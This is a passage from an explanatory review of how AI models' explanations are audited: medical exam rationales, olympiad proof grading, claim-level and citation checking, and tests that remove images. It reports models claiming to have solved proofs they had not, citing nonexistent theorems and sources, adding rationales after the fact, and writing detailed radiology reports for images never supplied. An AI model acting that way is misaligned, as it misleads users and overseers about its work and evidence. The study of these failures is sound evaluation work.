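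One question described an ex-smoker with chronic lung disease who had recently developed clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips, and asked for the most plausible cause. MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer. It rejected pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, because fibrosis "is not usually associated with digital clubbing", but fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing. The physician had rejected the other options because they would not produce clubbing so suddenly. A student who learned from MedGemma's explanation would get this question right but might miss fibrosis in a patient whose clubbing had developed slowly.

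| Model | Accuracy when asked only for the option | Accuracy when asked for reasons too | Right answers with a distractor rejected for a wrong reason (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 56% | 38% (27–51%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 73% | 19% (12–29%) |
| MedGemma-27B | 71% | 67% | 15% (9–25%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 77% | 62% | 13% (7–24%) |

Most of the individual reasons for rejecting distractors were fine. The judge labeled 64–74% valid, 14–18% the same as the physician's, and 11–21% wrong. Each answer rejects up to three distractors, so the share of answers with a fault can be higher than the share of faulty reasons. If each of three reasons independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, 27% of answers would contain at least one wrong reason.

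The smallest model did worst, but the intervals for the other three overlap heavily, so their order means little. Medical training made no detectable difference to how often a model gave wrong reasons. Gemma's 13% may also understate how often it gives wrong reasons. Its accuracy fell from 77% to 62% when it had to give reasons, and the count excludes the questions it then got wrong.

Sending a physician the answers a model is unsure about may help a hospital catch wrong answers, but probably not right answers with wrong reasons. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that a model gave its chosen option when asked only for the option's number. In the three larger models, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 80% of the time. But average confidence was no lower on right answers with a wrong reason than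 on those with sound reasons. The difference ranged from −0.004 to +0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1. The confidence that the models stated in words did not separate these two groups either.

The exam deducted a third of a point for each wrong answer, but leaving low-confidence answers blank never raised a model's score. This is because even the least confident tenth of each model's answers were right more often than the 25% expected from blind guessing.

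No physician has checked the judge's labels, and at least some are mistaken. One question asked which statement about a patient with diabetic kidney disease was true. Gemma rejected the option that heavy protein loss in the urine was unlikely, saying it was likely. The physician had given the same reason, but the judge labeled Gemma's wrong, as it did for two of the other models. Each model has only 60 to 79 right answers, so one such mistake can change its rate by more than a percentage point.

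The true rate could also be higher than reported. All 108 questions came from exams held years before the models' release, so the training data may have included some of the physicians' commentary. A model trained on it could repeat a good reason that it would not have produced for a new patient. The models were also small, and the researchers had turned off Qwen3's option to think before answering. The 13–38% estimate therefore applies to small models that answer directly, and stronger reasoning models may differ.

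### A sound reason may have had nothing to do with the answer

These audits test whether a rationale is grounded, not whether it produced the answer. MedGemma may have eliminated pulmonary fibrosis because it applied an incorrect rule about clubbing, but it may equally have chosen cancer as soon as it processed the word "ex-smoker" and added a reason for rejecting fibrosis afterwards.

The fall in Gemma's accuracy shows that a model's rationale can support a different answer from the one it gives when asked for the answer alone. Out of 108 questions, Gemma got about 83 right when asked only for the option and 67 right when it also had to give reasons. So on at least 16 questions, it chose the right option without reasons and a wrong one with them. The reasons it gave for those wrong options cannot explain why it chose the right ones. A developer who tests a model with explanations on may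 therefore be testing different behavior from what users get with explanations off.

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also tested whether the two models that accept images used them. They asked each of 171 exam questions with its own clinical image, with no image, and with an image from another question.

| Model | Own image | No image | Another question's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67.8% | 69.6% | 67.3% |
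| MedGemma-27B | 62.6% | 64.9% | 63.2% |

Giving the models the right image made no measurable difference to accuracy, and the confidence intervals rule out a benefit of more than about three points over no image. Removing or swapping the images changed 13–20% of the answers, so the models did not entirely ignore them, but the gains and losses canceled out. Each model answered more than half of the questions correctly in all three conditions, so the text alone was enough for those.

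In this test, the models gave only an option number, so there were no image descriptions to audit. But even accurate descriptions would not have revealed that the models did just as well with a picture of somebody else.

### Grading the answer and the proof

Mathematics is a better subject for audits because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. Graders can also judge a proof by reading it, without access to a patient or a scan. They can score the final answer and the argument separately, as Song and colleagues did with much easier problems.

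In early 2025, leading models matched top human competitors in contests that score only a final number. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Each model attempted the six problems four times, and two experts graded every solution on the usual seven-point scale. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%, and most scored below 5%.

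Petrov and colleagues point out that the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed. Many of the failed proofs treated a crucial step as trivial or assumed that a pattern in small cases held in general. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also cited theorems that the graders could not find, especially when it was struggling. In all four attempts at the last problem, it cited works that they could not locate.

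In one case, the reasoning was right but the final answer was wrong. The model QwQ worked out that every even number satisfied the conditions of a problem, but gave "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards models for putting a single answer in a box.

Olympiad problems are harder than those in final-number contests, so the low scores don't by themselves show that right answers come with bad arguments. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) avoided this mismatch by grading final answers and proofs on the same problems. They took 112 contest problems with a definite final answer, kept only the solutions that reached it, and had experienced competitors grade the proofs. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar final-answer accuracy. Also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%.

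The graders' own mistakes matter more for the smaller of these gaps. When two graders read the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each grader errs independently with probability *p*, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904,

which gives *p* ≈ 5%. An error rate of that size could account for much of Gemini's 8%, but not for o3's 30%.

The gap can be much wider when a short answer is easy to find by trying examples. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) turned inequality proofs into questions with short answers, such as which sign belongs between *a* + *b* and 2√(*ab*) for positive numbers. A model can try *a* = *b* = 1, which gives 2 on both sides, and then *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, which gives 5 and 4. It can then choose ≥ without proving anything. Sheng and colleagues used one model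 judge to check the final answer and four more to check the steps for common faults, including reliance on a few small cases. They counted a solution as correct only if it passed all five checks.

Under this rule, accuracy fell by up to 65.5 points across 29 models. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%, and o3 leveled off at around 31% however long it was allowed to reason. The exact figures depend on the judges, and the one that looked for calculation errors matched human labels only 71% of the time. But the low scores make sense, because finding the sign takes much less work than proving it is correct.

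### Why the rates are not comparable

The physicians found flaws in the explanations for 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct answers, while the Spanish study's figure for Gemma was 13%. The lower figure doesn't show that Gemma reasoned better, because it covers only Gemma's reasons for rejecting wrong options. GPT-4V's figure includes flawed image descriptions, which accompanied more than a quarter of its correct answers.

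Leaving the image descriptions out of the count would change GPT-4V's result a great deal, even with the same answers and the same marks from the physicians. The physicians faulted the medical knowledge in about 15 of its 169 right answers and the reasoning in about 21. Depending on the overlap, between 21 and 36 answers (12–21%) had at least one of these flaws, which is close to the rates for the three larger models on the Spanish exam.

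Graders also differ in how strictly they treat gaps in a proof. Dekoninck and colleagues told their graders which omissions were acceptable in a correct proof. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter standard that gives seven points to a complete argument and zero if any essential step is missing. In First Proof, which tests models on questions from mathematicians' own research, referees don't know which system wrote a solution. They rate it essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected, according to Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch*. A proof with one small, repairable gap could pass, score zero or need minor revisions, depending on who graded it.

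Even the wording of a grading scheme can affect the marks. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) graded proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and found that small problems of phrasing often misled its model judges and were a major source of disagreement with the human grades. It also reviewed every solution by hand. Comparisons are much more reliable when the same graders apply the same rules to the same problems, as they did with o3 and Gemini.

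### Where the newest models stand in mathematics

Scores from early 2025 are out of date for the best models. *MathArena* (2025) still reported scores below 40% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the most prestigious math contest for school students. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each earned 35 of 42 points on the same contest, enough for a gold medal. Google's result was officially certified, while former medalists graded OpenAI's proofs.

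By the 2026 contest, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could solve all six problems under the strict standard in the *AutoFyn Technical Report*. A different frontier model audited each proof, and three past medalists reviewed the audits. No run by the weaker models solved Problem 3.

Results are more mixed beyond school contests. *QEDBENCH* (2026) had experts grade university-level proofs by five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models were close to perfect on problems with a standard procedure but often failed where the argument depended on precise logic, even though they had learned the "form" of graduate-level reasoning. The best model got six or seven of First Proof's ten research questions basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

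These results show that the strongest models can now often write sound proofs, so we can no longer make the blanket claim that models only imitate mathematical reasoning. But a contest score doesn't measure how often a current model gives a bad argument for a correct final answer. Measuring that would require repeating Dekoninck and colleagues' comparison with current models.

Models also still write convincing but incomplete proofs. A system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron models officially entered the 2026 IMO and scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that two separate model-based evaluations had credited the system's proofs of Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each proof only one point. Human experts therefore still do most of the checking, which is expensive (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad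 Proofs?*, 2026).

If a model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, so mathematicians don't have to rely on graders. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved formal versions of all six 2026 IMO problems through repeated sessions of solving and reviewing. Persuasive wording can't help a flawed proof pass this check, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Chest X-rays can't be translated into Lean, so the nearest equivalent for a medical rationale is to split it into separate claims and check each one against a source.

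## Checking an explanation claim by claim

The physicians who audited GPT-4V gave one mark to each section of a rationale. A section can contain several statements, so a mark of "partially correct" doesn't show how many were wrong, or which ones. Claim-by-claim checking gives every statement its own label, in four steps:

1. Split the rationale into claims that someone could check one at a time.
2. Choose a reference to check them against, such as a document supplied with the question, sources that the model retrieved, or a key that experts wrote.
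3. Label each claim *supported* if the reference bears it out, *contradicted* if the reference conflicts with it, or *unverifiable* if the reference doesn't settle it.
4. Combine the labels into a score.

The simplest score is *claim-level support*:

claim-level support = supported claims / all claims.

Claim-by-claim checking grew out of Attributable to Identified Sources, a framework from Rashkin and colleagues. A statement s passes their test if a reader would agree that "According to P, s," where P is the source. Later researchers applied that test to each sentence of an answer and averaged the results. FActScore (2023) scored model-written biographies by the share of short facts that Wikipedia supported, and SAFE (2024) had a model check each fact with web searches.

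The way a checker splits the text can change the score. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to split answers into claims. GPT-4 made two claims from one sentence that gave the rates of iron-overload disease among men and women with a particular gene variant. If a source confirmed only the figure for men, the whole sentence would fail, but one of the two claims would pass. A doctor who checked 330 of GPT-4's claims found that all of them were in the original answers and that GPT-4 had missed only six statements.

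Splitting an explanation into claims can also leave fragments too short to check on their own. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer that attaches a source to the single word "tallest". The checker has to restore the full claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

Many studies label each claim only as supported or unsupported. This is simpler, but it gives a true detail that the source omits the same label as a false one.

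The rule for combining the labels can matter even more. In *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks*, Mishra, Rahman and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 facts from a database of everyday knowledge and had it write rationales for multiple-choice answers. Up to 80.4% of the rationales contained at least one statement that the facts supported. This is a very lenient test, since a rationale with one supported statement and seven false ones would pass.

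### The claim that decides the answer

Suppose a model answers B, bacterial pneumonia, to the invented exam question about the patient with a fever and a cough. Its explanation contains eight claims, which a checker compares with the case notes, the X-ray and a textbook.

| Claim | Reference | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is 58. | Notes | Supported |
| The patient has had a fever for four days. | Notes | Supported |
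| The cough is productive. | Notes | Supported |
| The heart looks normal. | X-ray | Supported |
| Neither lung has collapsed. | X-ray | Supported |
| Bacterial pneumonia commonly causes fever. | Textbook | Supported |
| The patient has not taken a long flight recently. | Notes | Unverifiable |
| Pulmonary embolism does not cause fever. | Textbook | Contradicted |

Six of the eight claims are supported, so claim-level support is 75%. But the model used the false claim about embolism to choose between the last two options. Without that claim, the rationale gives no good reason to prefer pneumonia, because the model never mentioned the white patch in the right lung.

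Now suppose another model writes that the patient is 68 and also mentions the flight, but cites the white patch instead of the false rule about embolism. A physician would readily prefer this rationale, but its claim-level support is the same as the first one's, at six of eight claims.

One way to separate them is to give important claims more weight:

weighted support = Σ*wᵢsᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*,

where *sᵢ* is 1 if claim *i* is supported and 0 otherwise, and *wᵢ* is its weight. The table below gives the decisive claim a weight of five and every other claim a weight of one. It also shows two pass/fail rules.

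| Scoring rule | Rationale with the false rule about embolism | Rationale with the wrong age |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported | 75% | 75% |
| Decisive claim counts five times | 50% | 83% |
| Every claim must hold | Fail | Fail |
| Every claim that the answer depends on must hold | Fail | Pass |

The weight of five is arbitrary, and someone has to decide which claims are decisive. A reasonable test is to cross out a claim and see whether the rest still favor a single option. Applying this test takes medical knowledge, so weighting loses some of the simplicity that makes claim counting attractive.

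An unweighted average is also easy to inflate. If the first model added eight true but irrelevant facts about pneumonia, its support would rise from 75% to 88%, but its argument would be no better. Wallat and colleagues describe a similar problem with citations. When asked how long Gabby spends in a coma in *The Choice*, a model answered three months. It cited sources for the word "novel" and for the title, which was already in the question, but not for "three months". A score that averages over the citations would mostly measure the two unnecessary ones.

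### When one bad claim fails the whole answer

FACTS Grounding, Google's test of whether answers stick to a supplied document, uses the strictest of these rules. Each of its 1,719 prompts contains a document and a request, such as summarizing a study of pregnancy outcomes. Jacovi and colleagues had model judges fail any response in which even one claim that needed support from the document lacked it.

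Under this rule, a model could do well by saying almost nothing. If someone asks why a company's revenue fell, the answer "The company faced challenges" is hard to fault. Jacovi and colleagues therefore had the judges disqualify responses that did not properly address the request.

Longer answers are more likely to fail under an all-or-nothing rule, just as giving three reasons per answer made the models on the Spanish exam more likely to make a mistake. If each claim independently has a 97% chance of being supported, a response with eight claims passes 78% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 40%.

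The scores also depend on the judges. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, lists Gemini 2.0 Flash as an early leader with 83.6%. In the version that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, the top score was 74.2%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is not evidence that models got worse, because Cheng and colleagues had replaced the judges and revised their instructions. (The new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, matched human raters on 76% and 72% of a set of test responses.)

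A high score would still be weak evidence of expert reasoning, because Jacovi and colleagues deliberately left out requests that needed specialist knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. A model can pass by accurately reporting what a medical document contains, which is easier than using the document to reach a diagnosis.

Cheng and colleagues' separate test with images shows how harsh the rule can be. In one case, the model had to describe a mural that spells out the first nine letters of the alphabet. Its response covered all four facts that human annotators had marked as essential, but it failed because it placed the artist's name in white text on the mural, when the name is in black text below it. Failing the response may be fair if the goal is a reliable caption, but when judging an argument, it would make more sense to ask whether the mistake affects the conclusion.

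### Medical calculations, one step at a time

Calculations are well suited to an every-step rule because each step depends on the ones before it. Doctors use standard formulas and scoring systems to estimate things like kidney function. MedCalc-Bench tests models on 55 of these, using patient notes. It originally graded only the final answer, with a 5% margin for numerical answers.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, had a model judge grade four things separately: whether the model chose the right formula, whether it took the right values from the note, whether its arithmetic was correct, and whether its final answer matched the key. A response counted as correct only if all four were right:

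correct = formula ∧ extraction ∧ calculation ∧ answer.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Wang and colleagues also tightened the numerical tolerance, so bad reasoning behind right answers doesn't explain the whole drop. They removed 108 faulty questions too, but that probably didn't lower the score, because about 45 of them had their upper and lower limits reversed and no answer could have passed.

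One of their cases shows what the original grading let through. High blood sugar lowers the measured level of sodium in the blood, so doctors correct for it. The patient's sodium was 127 and his glucose was 527, and the question specified this formula:

corrected sodium = 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2.

The model instead computed 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4. It used the wrong coefficient and didn't subtract 100, but the original grading counted the answer as correct because 135.4 is within 5% of 137.2.

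A 5% margin is loose here because most of the answer is the measured sodium, copied from the note. The correction is only about 10, and the margin is almost 7 in either direction, so any coefficient from about 0.008 to 0.040 would have passed with the rest of the formula unchanged. A tighter tolerance would also have caught this error, but checking the steps shows that the model used the wrong formula and did the arithmetic for it correctly.

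Two medical experts and two students graded 46 of the responses by hand. The table shows how often the model judge agreed with the experts and how often the experts agreed with each other, not how often models got each step right.

| Step | Judge and expert | Expert and expert |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 90.2% | 84.8% |
| Extraction | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Calculation | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Answer | 97.8% | 95.7% |

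With only 46 responses, one changed verdict moves the agreement between two people by about two percentage points, so most differences between the columns are too small to mean much. The largest gap in the experts' favor is in extraction, where a grader has to interpret the patient note. Agreement is highest for the final answer, but a reader learns the least about the reasoning from that part.

Grading the steps also helps a developer decide what to repair. Wang and colleagues built a system that looks up the formula and runs code to do the arithmetic. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, it cut formula errors by 78% and arithmetic errors by 83%, but it cut mistakes in taking values from the note by only 21%. From the final accuracy alone, a developer could tell that the system had helped, but not that reading the note was still a problem.

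### Real sources that do not support the claim

Most rationales don't come with an expert key, but many come with citations. Two measures are common:

citation precision = citations whose source supports the attached claim / all citations

citation recall = claims with at least one supporting citation / all claims that need one.

Suppose a rationale has eight claims that need citations, and five of them have one citation each. If four of the five sources support their claims, precision is 80% and recall is 50%. A model can raise its precision by citing sources only for the claims they are most likely to support, but this lowers its recall.

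A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because the source is real but doesn't support the claim. Readers can often catch an invented source by clicking the link. The second kind, a *misgrounded* citation, is harder to catch. A lawyer who follows the link finds a genuine judgment and may have to read most of it to learn that the court decided something else.

Wu and colleagues measured both failures with a system called SourceCheckup. They had GPT-4 write 1,200 medical questions from web pages. They then put the questions to five models and split the answers into claims. GPT-4 compared every claim with every source in the same answer, and its judgments matched the majority view of three doctors on 88% of 284 claim-source pairs.

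Models without web access gave working links only 40% to 70% of the time. Very few of the dead links the researchers looked up had ever been archived, so most of those pages probably never existed. Giving GPT-4 a search engine solved this problem, but around 30% of its claims still had no support in any source it listed, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such claim.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, covered seven models and gave similar figures for GPT-4o with web search. Across the models, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. These systems are old now, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but search access can probably still fix invented links without fixing unsupported claims.

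The two figures for GPT-4 with search also suggest that unsupported claims are concentrated in some of the answers. Answers in the sample that the doctor checked averaged between four and five claims. If the search answers were about as long and each claim independently had a 70% chance of being supported, fewer than one answer in five would be fully supported, but about half were. Some answers were probably well sourced throughout while others had several unsupported claims, so an average of 70% would not describe either kind well.

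SourceCheckup is lenient in that it counts a claim as supported if any source in the answer supports it, even one the model cited for a different claim. It is also strict, because it counts correct claims as unsupported if the cited pages don't mention them.

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues that medical systems should trace each claim to its source and correct it before anyone sees the answer. This would help with misgrounded citations if the checker can tell when a source supports a claim.

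### True claims can still make a bad explanation

A rationale can leave out what matters most even when every claim in it is true. A model could accurately describe the patient's age, fever and normal heart but never mention the white patch. Claim-level support would still be 100%, because the checker labels only what the model wrote.

To catch omissions, someone has to decide in advance what a good answer contains. For Cheng and colleagues' image test, annotators listed the essential facts beforehand, including those for the mural. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its responses and avoided contradictions in 58.8%, but did both in only 46.9%. GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (64.7%) but covered the essential facts less often (59.9%). A score based only on each model's claims would have favored GPT-5 without counting the essential facts its responses left out.

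For multiple-choice questions, Mishra and colleagues want a rationale to also give a reason against each of the other options. A checker could use this requirement as a simple checklist.

True claims can also fail to support the conclusion. An explanation might say, "The patient has a fever. Bacterial pneumonia commonly causes fever. Therefore this is bacterial pneumonia." Suppose all three statements are true. The same argument could still be made for any other illness that commonly causes fever, and a checker who assesses only whether each statement is true would miss this flaw.

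One remedy is to write out the hidden step as a separate claim, such as "fever distinguishes pneumonia from the other options". The textbook contradicts that claim, so the rationale would no longer get full marks. Wang and colleagues could check something similar because each calculation has a known formula for getting from the patient's values to the answer. A diagnosis rarely has such a formula, so a specialist usually has to supply the missing step and judge it.

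### Citations added after the answer

Models can add citations after they have settled on an answer, just as they can with rationales. Wallat and colleagues use the term *post-rationalization* for cases where a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may write "Berlin" because it learned this in training, and then cite a supplied page that confirms it.

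The researchers tested this with Command R+, which the company Cohere trained to answer questions from supplied documents. The model first wrote an answer without citations and then a version with them. The researchers then added short phrases that it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of other documents. A stray phrase is not evidence of which penguin is the largest, so a model that cites documents for their content should ignore it.

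When the researchers added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document for the original statement in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for documents that the model had rated relevant but had not cited, and 55% for documents that it had already cited for something else. These percentages cover only cases in which the model repeated the original statement when it answered again.

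Wallat and colleagues overstate this result when they summarize it as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. The 57% is how often the model cited a document containing a planted phrase in the most favorable condition, not the share of its ordinary citations that it had added afterwards. The low figure for random documents suggests that the model wasn't simply matching words. It seems to have cited documents that were on the right subject and contained the right phrase, whether or not they established the claim. The experiment tested only a compressed version of one model, and Wallat and colleagues say that other models need testing.

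They define a faithful citation as one whose source supports the statement and also helped cause it. If a model cites the page about Berlin but took nothing from it, the citation fails the second condition, and the model would still answer "Berlin" without the page.

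## Removing or swapping the evidence the explanation claims to use

Removing the page about Berlin would show whether the model needed it for its answer. Researchers can run the same kind of test on an X-ray by swapping the film and keeping everything else the same. If a rationale says that a white patch in the right lung points to pneumonia, a different film should change the description and will often change the answer.

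Suppose a model answers B to the pneumonia question and describes the white patch. A tester swaps in a film that shows clear lungs and asks again.

| | Rationale still reports the white patch | Rationale reports clear lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is still B | Neither depended on the film | The description depended on the film, but the answer may not have |
| Answer changes | The answer depended on the film, but the description did not | Both depended on the film |

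A doctor might reasonably stay with B after seeing the clear film, because the patient still has a fever and a productive cough. But nobody who had seen that film would still report a white patch, so the description can be a better test than the answer. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) scores this as the share of a rationale's visual claims that remain when the tester removes the image. Most studies record only the answer, because comparing two letters is much easier than comparing two descriptions.

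### Detailed descriptions of images nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, a Stanford team (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without any pictures. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a *mirage*. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

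Two models sometimes made up different details in answer to the same question. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 said kidney and cited its filtering units, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 said heart muscle and cited its branching fibers. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number. GPT-5 also wrote a radiology report on a chest X-ray, with sections for findings and impression, and concluded that there was no acute abnormality. A user who thought the upload had worked would have no reason to doubt the report.

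The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. In the companies' own chat apps, the models admitted more often that there was no image, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" largely reversed this. The 60% figure comes from questions without these additions, which are misleading and might also lead a person to assume at first that an image existed.

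That figure includes every confident answer, so "Spanish" in response to a question about a newspaper's language would count as much as an invented radiology report. The average therefore measures how often models failed to notice or mention the missing image, not how often they wrote a detailed rationale about it.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times for each kind, without supplying any images. It diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it gave normal results and refusals combined. The wording may have encouraged these answers, because the prompt asked for a "final diagnosis" of the user's own scan or mole, and people who ask for one often have a reason to worry. Such answers could still harm someone whose photograph of a harmless mole failed to upload.

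Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* noted that the study, posted in March 2026, had not yet been peer reviewed. The newest models tested in the study were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All three now have successors, so the rates may be out of date.

### How much accuracy survives without the images

The same team then gave four models six standard benchmarks with and without the images. They define the *mirage score* as

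mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was usually higher on the medical ones.

MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, shows how to work out the score. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of 1,042 questions correctly without images, or 43.8%, and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score is therefore 43.8 / 61.5 = 0.71. But each question has five options, so a model that guessed blindly would already get 20%. Subtracting chance from both figures gives

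(43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20) = 0.57.

The correction matters even more on yes/no questions. A model that scores 76% with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of about 0.66, although it has learned nothing from the text. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven smaller models on yes/no questions about medical images, and the models' average results were close to this example.

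| Test | Without images | With images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Yes/no medical questions, seven models | 54.4% | 76.2% | 0.71 | 0.17 |

GPT-5.1 and the seven smaller models have the same mirage score, but without the images GPT-5.1 kept more than half of its advantage over guessing, while the smaller models kept about a sixth. In *LiteMedCoT-VL*'s image-removal test (2026), two small models kept none, falling to 21.9% on four-option medical questions, where guessing would score 25%.

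Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. On yes/no questions, random guessing would meet this standard, because it scores about 50% and images can add at most 50 points more. The statement also conflicts with the counts they give for Gemini 3 Pro. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, a test of expert medical knowledge, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points. These counts come from a later part of the paper and may reflect a separate run, but in them the strongest of the three models on MicroVQA gained the most from the images.

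The benchmark prompts also pushed the models to answer. They referred to an image that was not there, and most told the model that it "MUST select exactly one answer". A model that said it needed the image would have broken the instructions and scored zero.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

Benchmark designers often tell a model to guess without the image to find questions that don't need one. Asadi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1, and its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tested. On MMMU-Pro, which covers college subjects, it did worse in 23 categories, better in five and equally well in two.

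They suggest that a model works differently when it behaves as though it has an image, using patterns in the questions that it does not use when it explicitly guesses. If so, designers who rely on a model's guesses to find questions it can answer from the text will miss many of them.

However, the new instruction added both a notice that the image was missing and a request for GPT-5.1 to write the reason for its choice. Gemma did worse on the Spanish residency exam when it had to give reasons, so the request for a reason might explain part of GPT-5.1's drop. Asking for a reason in both conditions would make the comparison fairer.

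### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions about chest X-rays from the text alone. They took a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot accept images and trained it on 100,000 questions from the ReXVQA benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On questions it had not seen, it scored higher than every frontier model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

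The model had learned patterns from training on 100,000 questions from the same source. The radiologists had not studied those questions, so the result doesn't mean that the model was better at radiology. As with the model that Chandak and colleagues trained on answer options alone, the result shows that these patterns exist, but not that other models use them.

The model described findings on the X-rays in its explanations, but it had no image input, so none of the visual detail can have come from an X-ray. Asadi and colleagues say that some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's reference explanations. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that any model used the X-ray.

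### What is left after removing the compromised questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean to make existing benchmarks fairer:

1. Give every model in the comparison the whole benchmark without images.
2. Delete each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Test the models on the remaining questions with the images restored.

On MicroVQA, the filter left 240 of 1,042 questions. Accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% for GPT-5.1 and from 68.8% to 23.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. The models may have hardly been using the images, but the filter can also lower scores for other reasons.

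First, B-Clean deletes many questions that nobody can answer from the text. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, and B-Clean would delete all of those. This wastes questions, although it wouldn't by itself make the rest harder.

The remaining questions are probably harder, because a model that knows a subject well is more likely both to guess the answer from the text and to interpret the image correctly. Deleting the questions it can guess leaves a larger share on subjects it knows less well, where it would do worse even if it always used the image. Questions with a wrong answer key also tend to remain, since a good model rarely picks the keyed answer with or without the image. If 5% of the original questions had wrong keys and all of them remained, they would make up 22% of the cleaned set.

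The filter also lowers the scores of the models used for filtering. A model that ignored images and always gave the same answer to the same text would score 0% on the cleaned set, because B-Clean would have deleted every question that model got right. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from blind guessing, perhaps partly because the text suggested wrong answers. Having microscopists answer the same 240 questions would help show how much of the drop comes from the questions' difficulty.

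On MMMU-Pro, by contrast, the same filter lowered GPT-5.1's score only from 76.0% to 67.1% and left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 68%. GPT-5.1 had answered all the remaining questions wrong without the images, and chance was 25%, so it must have used the images for many of them. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures and say they do not claim that models never use images. Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called their paper "damning", which fits the invented descriptions better than it fits these results.

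### Questions that need the picture

Another way to avoid questions that can be answered from the text alone is to have doctors pick out those that need the image. For *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The questions came from the same *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz that Jin and colleagues had used for their audit. The text might consist only of "What is the diagnosis?" and a list of five diseases.

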